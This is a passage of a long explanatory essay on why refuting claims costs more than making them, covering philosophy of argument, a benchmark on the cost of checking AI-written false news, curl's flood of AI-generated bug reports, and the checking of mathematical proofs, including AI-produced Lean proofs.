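The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends something similar to Alexander's policy in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). The policy may seem intellectually dishonest, since Alexander rejects a conclusion without being able to say what is wrong with the argument. Fantl starts from the claim that a person can know something even while facing an argument against it that seems flawless. Most people can't find the faulty step in Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves, for example, but they still know that things move. If someone knows that a conclusion is false, he also knows that any argument for it is misleading, and a misleading argument shouldn't change his mind.

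Fantl adds that a lack of expertise can make it easier to justify dismissing an argument. An amateur will often miss the flaw in a sophisticated argument, so his failure to find one is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. An expert who fails to find a flaw has more reason to worry. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur helps in this way. The amateur's confidence in his original belief may be as unreliable as his judgement of the argument, in which case he didn't have the knowledge that Fantl's reasoning requires.

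This is a serious problem in Velikovsky's case because, while everybody knows that things move, few people know when Hatshepsut reigned except by trusting historians. Fantl's argument therefore helps only readers who already have good grounds for that trust.

Gwern Branwen's essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* describes the same move in logical terms. A valid argument shows that if its premises are true, so is its conclusion. The reader can accept the conclusion, or reject it and infer that at least one premise is false. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world this way, because he was surer that he had a hand than of any premise in their arguments. A reader can likewise be surer that Venus didn't nearly hit the Earth than that Velikovsky interpreted every myth correctly.

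The essay also warns that the move can be used to defend fanaticism. A creationist who is certain of the Bible's chronology can dismiss all the evidence of geology as misleading in the same way. Moore is reasonable and the creationist is not because Moore can better support his starting point, which is a difference the logic doesn't settle.

Branwen quotes Gary Drescher's distinction, from the book *Good and Real*, between countering an argument and invalidating it. Countering means giving a separate argument for the opposite conclusion, while invalidating means finding the step that fails. This may explain why Alexander kept changing his mind. If each side only counters the other, a reader can find every argument convincing and never learn where the error is.

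#### The feeling of clarity

Alexander's first reading felt like suddenly understanding something, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that this feeling can mislead. Nobody has time to investigate everything, he writes, so people tend to stop once a matter seems clear. Someone who wants to mislead them can design a system of ideas that produces the feeling without the understanding. Conspiracy theories do this well because they explain many events with one hidden cause. In Velikovsky's books, one comet explains the plagues, and one mistake about dates explains why Egyptian historians seem not to mention them.

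True theories can also feel clear, so a feeling of clarity is not evidence that a theory is false. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, volcanoes and the matching coasts of Africa and South America, and learning about it can be just as satisfying. Nguyen advises people to be suspicious when clarity comes too easily. That advice would have led Alexander to read the rebuttals sooner, but it would not have helped him judge them.

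### Whether argument favours the truth

Alexander himself defends reasoned argument in Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He calls it an asymmetric weapon, one that works better in the long run for people who are right. He argues that violence, stirring speeches and well-made documentaries work equally well for either side, so whoever wins with them wins by luck. A tobacco company, for example, can film a moving story as easily as a health agency can.

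Alexander's claim is about debates in which two people with opposing views both choose to take part, respect each other, have no audience to impress, keep to one subject and accept that they may be wrong. Gish's debates did not meet most of these conditions. Even under good conditions, Alexander expects each conversation to move someone only part of the way.

A small advantage can become a large one when many people judge independently. If 1,000 people each have a 52 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. But if they lack the independence that Goldman asked about, and all take their opinion from the same book, the majority is right only 52 per cent of the time.

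The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier goes further and denies that ordinary people are easy to fool. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that humans could not have come to depend on communication unless they were good at rejecting harmful messages. People compare what they hear with what they already believe, and they want good reasons or a trustworthy source before they change their minds. He thinks they usually reject a message when they can't evaluate it properly. He points out that most propaganda and political advertising persuades few people who weren't already sympathetic.

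There is good evidence that people recognise sound arguments when they can check them. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a well-known logic puzzle, which 9 per cent of those working alone solved, compared with 75 per cent of the small groups that discussed it. Once somebody in a group explains the answer to such a puzzle, the others can check it, but lay readers of *Ages in Chaos* can't check Velikovsky's arguments in this way.

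Mercier could reply that Velikovsky's readers risked nothing, since someone can enjoy the idea that Venus was once a comet and live as before. The AIDS forum is a harder case for him, because one woman there reported flushing her pills down the drain. But she had been told to take 12 a day, hated taking medicine even for a cold and had a husband who tested negative. She may have been looking for a reason to stop more than she was fooled.

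Alexander and Mercier agree more than they seem to, since both expect people to reject strange ideas that they can't assess. They differ over what happens to a reader who does listen. In Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), Alexander admits that more thought can lead away from the truth. If the easy arguments favour the wrong side and the hard ones favour the right side, the views of a person who studies the question will get worse before they get better. Alexander gives his own views on the minimum wage as an example. He supported it at 15 because it gave poor people money, opposed it at 20 because basic economics implied that it destroyed jobs, and supported it again at 25 after reading some studies. At 30 he had found large reviews on both sides and was hopelessly confused.

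Argument probably favours the truth among people who have the ability and time to check each other's work, as Egyptologists for the most part do. A teenager reading *Ages in Chaos* alone is not in that position, and he does better to rely on the outcome of the Egyptologists' arguments than to try to work through them himself.

### The price of dismissal

A person who dismisses every unfamiliar argument will also dismiss the true ones. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and drifted apart. He had matching fossils and rocks from both sides of the Atlantic. But he was an outsider to geology, most geologists came to oppose him, and the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. A lay reader in 1930 who used Goldman's evidence would have put Wegener in much the same category as Velikovsky. By the end of the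 1960s most geologists accepted that continents move.

Alexander accepts this drawback. He thinks people who never develop epistemic learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. The policy therefore suits some people better than others. An ordinary reader lost almost nothing by rejecting Wegener, but a geologist who refused to listen could miss the most important discovery in his field.

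Experts can't follow up every odd theory either, but they don't have to stay silent. In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, McCormick (2024) argues, against Fantl, that people can fruitfully engage with claims they know to be false, even if they don't expect to change their own minds. An Egyptologist who answers Velikovsky won't change his own view of when the Exodus happened, but he may give lay readers the answer they couldn't work out for themselves.

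Alexander suggests putting less pressure on ideas that might be right to win at once. He notes that the Sun-centred theory of the planets explained less than the Earth-centred theory for a while, and survived because people tolerated it long enough for its supporters to improve it. Wegener's theory of continental drift needed about 50 years to win acceptance. Much of the decisive evidence came from the sea floor, which nobody could survey properly before he died in 1930.

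## The cost of checking machine-written articles and bug reports

Velikovsky worked on his theories for years, so his critics had only a handful of books to answer. A language model can write a false news article for about a cent. The journalist Jeff Yates needed three days to check a video that a pineapple importer had made in 15 minutes, but that is a single case. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives prices for both writing and checking thousands of articles.

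### One cent to write, 18 cents to check

The September 2026 benchmark covers 5,880 articles from seven AI models, on 60 topics in areas such as health, politics and finance. Half the articles were meant to be invented stories, and the other half misleading versions of true ones. A Claude agent with web search then checked the claims in them. On average, writing an article cost 1.45 US cents and checking it cost 17.86 cents, 12.4 times as much.

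The researchers got the writing costs directly from data the model providers returned with each article. They had to estimate the checking costs, so they counted the agent's web searches at 2.5 cents each, the price of a commercial search service, and calculated the cost of its reading and reasoning from the length of its transcripts.

Searches account for 11.46 of the 17.86 cents, or nearly two thirds. The agent made four or five per article, and a single search costs more than writing the average article. A model that makes up a story doesn't have to look anything up. The agent also had to read and reason about the pages it found, which cost another 6.40 cents, also more than writing an article.

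| Model that wrote the article | Writing (cents) | Checking (cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |

The ratio varies so much mainly because some models are far cheaper than others. Grok's articles cost 40 per cent more to check than Gemini's, but Gemini's cost 33 times as much to write. The overall ratio is therefore close to Brandolini's ten only by coincidence. If searches cost a tenth as much, the ratio would be about 5. The averages leave out failed attempts, in which a model refused or produced something unusable. If half of all attempts failed and cost as much as the successful ones, the ratio would be about 6.

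### What the ratio leaves out

The figures don't include human labour. At $30 an hour, 17.86 cents pays for 21 seconds of a fact-checker's time, while Yates's three days would cost $720. The agent cost less partly because it did less than Yates. It could search public web pages but couldn't call an expert or see unpublished records, so it didn't always reach a verdict. Articles that looked harder to check contained more claims for which it found too little evidence either way.

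The articles also mixed truth with falsehood. The invented stories often cited real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, alongside experts who don't exist. The agent found support for about 80 per cent of the claims in some groups of rewritten articles, and about 96 per cent of those in the originals. If one claim in five is false, a checker who tests three at random has a 51 per cent chance of finding no false ones.

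However, the ratio is based on checking every article, and fact-checkers can ignore those that hardly anybody reads. They still have to decide which ones to ignore, and Huang and colleagues worry that machine-written articles will look important enough to take up time fact-checkers need for other things.

A refuter can also reuse one check against every article that makes the same claim. Writing 13 articles costs 18.85 cents, so if they all repeat one falsehood, checking it once costs less than writing them. But a claimant can produce 13 different falsehoods for the same money, which is a written form of the Gish gallop. Chatbots that argue with believers in conspiracy theories are evidence that AI can cut the refuter's costs too.

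### False bug reports at curl

The developers of curl have had to spend their own working hours checking machine-written bug reports. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with about 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In 2019 the project began paying rewards, called bug bounties, for reports of genuine security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 flaws, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, had considered the scheme a success.

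By then many people were asking AI models to find flaws in curl and submitting the output as bug reports. These reports looked professional but described flaws that did not exist. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) put this "AI slop" at about 20 per cent of the year's reports. Only about 5 per cent of all reports described genuine flaws, so most of the bad ones were not obviously AI-generated. Stenberg suspected that people had used AI for many of those too.

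Each report took three or four members of curl's seven-person security team 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. One report in 20 was genuine, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours reading reports for every real flaw. Eight reports arrived in one week that July, and some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

The problem got worse over the winter. In his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, of 20 December 2025, Stenberg counted twelve reports through HackerOne, the website that handled curl's bounty, and none was genuine. In the next issue, of 27 December, he counted nine reports, one of them genuine, and mentioned a 736-line report. In January, seven reports came in within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*.

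Stenberg had already tried less drastic measures. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes a form on which people reporting bugs had to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and after that nobody did. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public worked a little better, but not well enough. He ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

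### When the reports are true

At first there were fewer reports, although *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 noted that some slop was still arriving. In March the reports suddenly got better. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15 or 16 per cent of them were genuine by April, at least as high a share as before the AI slop began. They were also arriving at twice the 2025 rate.

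Better AI models probably did more to stop the false reports than anything curl did, including ending its bounty. When a reader asked on social media what curl had done, Stenberg replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Still, the two causes are hard to separate because curl had dropped its rewards only a month earlier.

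True reports take more work than false ones. The team can close a false report once somebody has shown that it is wrong. When a report is true, they also have to repair the code, find out which versions have the flaw and write a public warning. In mid-2025, the team received two reports a week and 5 per cent were genuine, so they had one real flaw to fix every ten weeks. By May 2026 they were getting more than one report a day. If 15 per cent of those were genuine, they had about one real flaw to fix every week.

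Some people advised Stenberg to ignore anything that involved AI. He answers in *ignore the slop* that this would leave users with real security holes. The release he announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) fixed 22 flaws in October, including one of the most serious in years. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic had found that flaw with the company's automatic scanner.

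In November the same scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the team made of them:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Genuine vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a security problem | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing, and 11 of those bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. Most reports were wrong only in calling the bug a "vulnerability". An AI model can add this word without effort, while the team has to work out whether an attacker could exploit the bug.

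Most of the claims that now overwhelm curl are at least partly true, unlike the bullshit that Brandolini's law describes. Checking them is still a large part of the work, and repairs add to it. Since 26 October the team has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where outsiders can help to assess and fix them. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone to challenge the team's verdicts. However, public reporting also lets attackers read about minor flaws before users have the fix.

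Other projects have similar trouble. The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, stopped taking new reports. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, 80 per cent of its payments had gone to people who found flaws and 20 per cent to support for repairs. HackerOne said that AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and repairing them. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, had relied on the fund for its rewards and had to pause its own bounty, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

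### Why a bad report can be worth sending

A bounty can make it profitable to send reports that are almost certainly wrong. Suppose the reward is R, the chance that a report is genuine is p, and writing it costs the reporter c in effort. If the project also takes a deposit D and keeps it when the report fails, the reporter's average gain is

gain = pR − c − (1 − p)D

If a bug report takes $1 of effort and has a 1 per cent chance of earning a $500 reward, the reporter gains $5 − $1 = $4 on average. Someone who sends 100 such reports expects to make $400, while a team like curl's would spend at least 150 hours reading them. A $10 deposit, lost if the report earns no reward, would cost the reporter another $9.90 per report on average and turn the gain into a loss of $5.90.

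| Chance that the report is genuine | $500 reward | $500 reward, $10 deposit | No reward or deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$4.00 | −$5.90 | −$1.00 |
| 5% | +$24.00 | +$14.50 | −$1.00 |
| 50% | +$249.00 | +$244.00 | −$1.00 |

A deposit hardly affects good researchers, who nearly always get it back. But a $10 deposit deters only people whose reports succeed less than about once in 46 tries. In mid-2025, 5 per cent of the reports sent to curl were genuine. At that rate, the deposit would have to exceed $25 to make the average report unprofitable.

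The calculation also assumes that reporters know their chances of success. Stenberg thinks advertising for AI tools has misled many of them into believing they are helping. Someone who wrongly thinks his report has a 50 per cent chance expects to gain $244 and will pay the deposit, at least until he has lost it a few times.

Without a reward, nobody earns money from a report, even a good one. Stenberg accepted that curl might lose some skilled professionals as a result. Ending the reward also doesn't remove every motive for a bad report, because people want credit for finding a flaw. Genuine flaws get a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One reporter wanted a CVE for a bug that the curl team considered harmless, and appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked the team for its reasons in February, May and June 2026, received much the same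 answer each time, and finally agreed with it.

### Deposits, demonstrations, reputation and caps

curl never introduced a deposit. Stenberg thought that charging people to report a problem would be hostile in a project that tries to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to handle the payments. A fee that means little to a professional in California could stop a student in a poor country. The reporter also has to trust the project to return the money, although the project decides whether the report was good enough. Somebody would have to settle in advance whether a real bug that isn't a security problem earns a refund. In November this would have decided 36 of the 45 cases.

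Requiring a demonstration means more work for the reporter but no expense. Stenberg asks for a reproducer, a small program that the team can run to see the flaw happen. If a report lacks one, Stenberg explains, the team has to write it, because the developers need the program anyway to test their repair. Requiring a reproducer puts the burden of proof on the reporter and lets the team test the evidence before studying the argument.

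Requiring a program that reproduces the bug used to shut out people who had noticed a real flaw but didn't have the skill to write one. AI has mostly removed that obstacle, since Stenberg says that a reproducer now takes "just a prompt or two". The requirement is therefore less useful for limiting the number of reports, but a working demonstration is just as good evidence as before, because a program can't trigger a bug that isn't there, however easy it is to write. Mathematicians can similarly require a proof that a computer has checked.

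A reproducer still can't show how much a bug matters. All 45 reports in November came with one. Some AI-written reports combine curl's settings in ways no real user would, so the demonstration works but the bug poses almost no danger.

Screening reporters by reputation takes less effort for everybody because it uses work they have already done. HackerOne lowers users' scores when projects reject their reports, but a low score does little to deter someone who can open a new account. To prevent this, a project has to treat newcomers with suspicion. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) shows how such restrictions can escalate. After receiving more than 30 reports in a month, the project required a minimum score but still let newcomers send a few reports. On 19 February it stopped newcomers from using the form and told them to contact the security team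 through a chat service.

Requiring reporters to have a track record could hurt curl, because most of its reports come from people it has never heard from before. A beginner who finds a serious flaw has no record yet, and couldn't build one if every project had the same rule. Node.js partly avoids this problem by leaving its chat open to newcomers, where writing to a person takes more effort than filling in a form.

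A cap limits the number of claims without anyone having to judge them. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists share papers, usually before journals have reviewed them, began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. It had received 40,363 papers that September, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. They led to almost 9,000 support requests for its staff and volunteer moderators. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap. Before AI, she explains, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators had to restrain only the few who went well beyond it.

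The cap didn't bring the total down in its first month. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The number might have grown more without the cap, but a limit of two can't do much about growth that comes from many people sending one or two papers each. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that large collaborations can also get round the limit easily by taking turns, because it applies to the person who submits a paper.

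Unlike the other measures, a cap mainly restricts people who write many papers, whether their work is good or bad. Someone who writes one worthless paper a month is unaffected, but a careful researcher who writes three good ones has to hold one back or find a co-author to submit it. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is limiting science to the pace of its volunteer moderators when AI lets honest researchers work much faster. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which gives authors a reason to check their work before submitting it but penalises them if a moderator wrongly rejects a paper.

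curl used the strictest possible cap in July 2026, when it accepted no vulnerability reports at all so that its developers could rest. Customers with paid support contracts could still get help. Anyone else who found a flaw that month, however serious, had to wait until 3 August to report it.

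## Wrong proofs in mathematics

Mathematics is the standard counterexample to Brandolini's law, because a colleague can refute a proof that took years to write by finding one bad step in an afternoon. Hodges (1998), in *An editor recalls some hopeless papers*, mentions an algebraist who published a long paper that looked like a major advance. The argument needed a family of numbers that satisfied a very large set of equations and inequalities, but no numbers could satisfy one small group of them. This was obvious once somebody had pointed it out.

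A critic can refute a proof by finding one wrong step, so the author has to get every step right. If a proof has 500 steps and the author has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance that all 500 are right is only 61 per cent. The critic also knows where to look for errors, since all the steps are on the page.

Some errors in a proof can be repaired. The startup Axiom Math recently used AI to translate the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages, into code that a computer can check. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable. To refute a proof, a critic has to find an error that the author can't repair, and even then the theorem may still be true.

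### Why one example can be enough

Whether a claim is easier to prove or to refute depends on its form, as the philosopher Karl Popper explained in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934). One white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black, but no number of black ravens proves it. One white raven also proves the claim that a white raven exists somewhere, but no finite search refutes that claim, since the bird may always be somewhere the searchers haven't looked.

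In 1769 Leonhard Euler made a conjecture which implies that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted it in a paper of two sentences, with an example from a computer search:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone can check this with a pencil in a few minutes. A single example also refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for 87 years. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Fable found the example in the summer of 2026.

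Mathematicians can sometimes refute an existential claim too, by proving that no example can exist. A proof of a few lines shows that no fraction squares to exactly 2, which testing a billion fractions could not do. Such proofs are rare outside mathematics. Duane Gish's claim about bullfrog proteins and the claim that vaccines harm some unidentified group of children are both existential. Whoever makes such a claim should supply the example, because one is enough to prove it.

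### Cantor's critics

In 1891 the German mathematician Georg Cantor gave a short proof that there are more real numbers (roughly, all the numbers that can be written as decimals, including endless ones) than positive whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. Suppose somebody claims to have a numbered list of all the decimals between 0 and 1. Cantor's method, known as the diagonal argument, produces a decimal that is not on the list. In Hodges' version, its first digit after the decimal point is 4 if the first number on the list has a 5 there, and 5 otherwise. Its second digit depends in the same way on the second digit of the second number, and so on.

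| Place on the list | Number | Digit to look at | Digit of the new number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5182… | 5 (first) | 4 |
| 2 | 0.3333… | 3 (second) | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1459… | 5 (third) | 4 |
| 4 | 0.7071… | 1 (fourth) | 5 |

The new number starts 0.4545. It differs from the first number in the first decimal place, from the second in the second, and so on, so it isn't on the list. Since this works for any list, no list can contain every real number.

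Over about twenty years as a referee and editor, Hodges, a logician in London, received attempted refutations of Cantor's proof from some two dozen people, almost all amateurs. A common complaint was that Cantor had put the whole numbers in the wrong order. These critics argued that if he had taken all the odd numbers first, for example, and then the even numbers, he could have used the even numbers for the decimals his list missed.

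An expert can answer this in two sentences. Every whole number still has one decimal attached to it, so we can list the decimals in the order of their whole numbers. The diagonal argument then produces another number that is missing from the list.

Hodges' own, more basic objection was that these critics had not found anything wrong in Cantor's proof. They had offered a different argument that failed to reach his conclusion, and that failure has no bearing on whether his proof is valid.

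It is much harder to explain this to someone who doesn't see why he has to find a faulty step. Some authors wanted to allow whole numbers with infinitely many digits. Hodges usually replied with a quick correction: they were right about those numbers, but "natural number" already had a different meaning. One or two had a counterargument ready, that any object at all can belong to a series of natural numbers. This raises a hard philosophical question, and Hodges admits that it might be difficult to write an answer that everyone working on the foundations of mathematics would accept.

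Hodges did not think that most of his authors were mad or even unusually confused. One complained that Cantor simply assumes there is a list, but Hodges found that Evert Beth, a distinguished logician, was just as confused about what it means to assume something for the sake of argument. *are the reals really uncountable* (2010) describes students following the proof line by line without really grasping it. Hodges guesses that Cantor's proof is often the first argument people meet whose conclusion is unrelated to anything they can picture.

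The engineer William Dilworth published a paper claiming to refute Cantor in the journal of the Wisconsin Academy of Sciences, Arts and Letters. The mathematician Underwood Dudley called him a crank, and Dilworth sued for libel in 1995. The court dismissed the case. Refuting Dilworth to the satisfaction of other mathematicians took little effort, but probably no amount of effort would have satisfied Dilworth himself.

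### A week's work on P versus NP

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, sent several experts a manuscript of about 100 pages in which he claimed to prove that P does not equal NP. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts already believed, as Deolalikar did, that the answer was no.

The manuscript soon reached the internet, where mathematicians and computer scientists, including Terence Tao, discussed it on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog and collected their objections on a shared website. One objection did not depend on finding the faulty step. Deolalikar had argued from the way the solutions of a hard problem form clusters, but the solutions of some easy problems cluster in much the same way, so his argument seemed to prove that easy problems were hard. Neil Immerman,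 an expert on the kind of logic Deolalikar had used, then identified serious flaws in the part of the proof that relied on it. After about a week, hardly any experts still thought the proof could work.

Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, showed lay readers that he doubted the proof without having to work through 100 pages. Before anyone had found a fatal error, he promised to add $200,000 of his own money to Deolalikar's prize if the proof turned out to be right.

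If 20 experts each spent 20 hours on the manuscript, they spent 400 hours in total, probably far less than Deolalikar spent writing it. He got this attention because he was a professional who knew the field. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Checking 100 such proofs a year at 400 hours each would take 20 mathematicians working full time. In practice, experts ignore most of these proofs and accept a small risk of missing a correct one.

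### The abc conjecture

Shinichi Mochizuki's proof shows that naming the faulty step may not end a dispute, even among experts. The abc conjecture is about positive whole numbers with no common factor for which a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30. Here c is bigger than d, which is unusual. The conjecture, as O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, states it, is that for every ε > 0 only finitely many such sums satisfy

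c > d^(1 + ε)

Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, announced a proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. It filled four papers totalling about 500 pages and relied on a theory of his own that almost nobody else understood. Three months later the mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued that he hadn't proved anything yet. She thought a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and that it was his job to do that rather than theirs to work out what he meant.

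In March 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent several days in Kyoto discussing Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture with him. They concluded that it had a gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, and that no small change could repair it. Mochizuki answered that they had treated objects that his theory keeps distinct as if they were identical, and had refuted only their own simplified version of the theory. A Kyoto journal published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor, though he took no part in the decision.

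Anyone could confirm the mistake in the algebraist's equations. But a mathematician has to learn Mochizuki's theory to judge whether Scholze and Stix simplified it too much, and few are willing to spend years on a theory that may be worthless.

Project LANA, a team in Japan, began preparing in autumn 2023 to put the theory into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In July 2026, the team could not yet say whether Mochizuki had proved the conjecture (*"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory*, ZEN University, 2026). Many members still did not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. Mochizuki's papers treat two calculations as equivalent at this step without clearly explaining why, and the team did not know whether the gap was in the proof or in its own understanding. Mochizuki is also working on a Lean version of this step.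 In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), he presents Lean as a tool for communication.

Another proof may settle the abc conjecture first. In December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved it with a great deal of help from the company's model Claude. They had not yet published the proof, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic araştırmacısı, yapay zekayla matematiğin önemli problemlerini çözdüğünü öne sürdü* (2026). Hunt's *Levent Alpöge* (2026) reports that the announcement came with 41 Lean files that state results but leave the proofs blank. A complete proof would show that the conjecture is true, but not that Mochizuki's argument for it was sound.

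### Making the claimant do the work

In a Lean proof, the author breaks the argument into steps so basic that a program can check each one. If a step is missing, the program rejects the proof, and the burden of supplying the step falls on the author, as O'Neil wanted. Mochizuki could not get a Lean proof accepted by saying that his critics had misunderstood Corollary 3.12.

Until recently, writing a computer-checkable proof took so much work that hardly anyone did it. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, in 1998. The referees spent years on his proof and could say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. He then led a project to write a version that a computer could check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that this took about 20 work-years.

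AI has made this much faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in September 2026, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Claude also wrote a version in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it unreadable. At five minutes a page, one person would need more than ten working years to read it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checking program accepted the whole Lean proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds and another in about 28 minutes, both on powerful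 computers. The people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof the day after its release, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge was still trying to absorb its mathematics.

### What people still have to check

A checking program can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author says it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone writing it in Lean, one such program, might put "natural numbers" instead of positive ones. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that statement is false and nobody can prove it. A mistake that made the statement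 easy to prove would be worse, because the program would accept the proof.

The Lean statement of the Riemann Hypothesis needed little checking by hand, because it is two lines long and experts had already vetted it and put it in Lean's standard library. Other statements need much more checking. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines just to state. Axiom's classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

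The checking program may also have bugs, and Lean's developers had to fix a serious one in 2026. The Riemann proof therefore went through several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model, with solutions to hundreds of open problems. Lean code came with 290 of the theorems, but Buzzard reports on Xena that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. The company later withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error.

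Brandolini's law may come to apply to mathematics papers that lack Lean code. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, which are often quick to check. If an expert whose time is worth $50 an hour needs 40 hours to check one of the other proofs, checking it costs $2,000, or 2 to 20 times as much as producing it. A mathematician can avoid this cost by declining to read AI-written proofs that lack a Lean version.

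### Why most public disputes have no such checker

Lean works because mathematicians agree on the axioms and on what counts as a proof. Most public disputes depend on observations instead. A program can check the arithmetic in the Danish vaccine studies, but not whether a doctor recorded the right diagnosis or whether parents who vaccinate differ from those who don't.

The two sides would also have to agree on the exact claim. The CDC's statement that studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism would pass any test of logic, but many people will take it to mean that a link is likely. A checker can't prevent this misreading, just as Lean can't stop a reader from assuming that the code published with a paper proves its main theorem.

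Mathematicians have to trust each other too. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) points out that no researcher can check every result he relies on, so most go by whether they know the author or trust the journal. They can rely on a stranger's proof if it has been checked in Lean, which gives the stranger a reason to use Lean. Without it, Alpöge could hardly have convinced number theorists with 250,000 unreadable pages. Gish had no comparable reason to produce his bullfrog protein, since he could keep drawing large audiences without it.

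## False stories and corrections on Twitter and X

On Twitter, renamed X in 2023, anyone can pass on a story with a tap or two, whereas Duane Gish needed a hall and an audience to spread his claim about bullfrog proteins. The site also records who passed each story on. In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral used those records to test a claim close to Swift's complaint that falsehood flies and truth limps after it.

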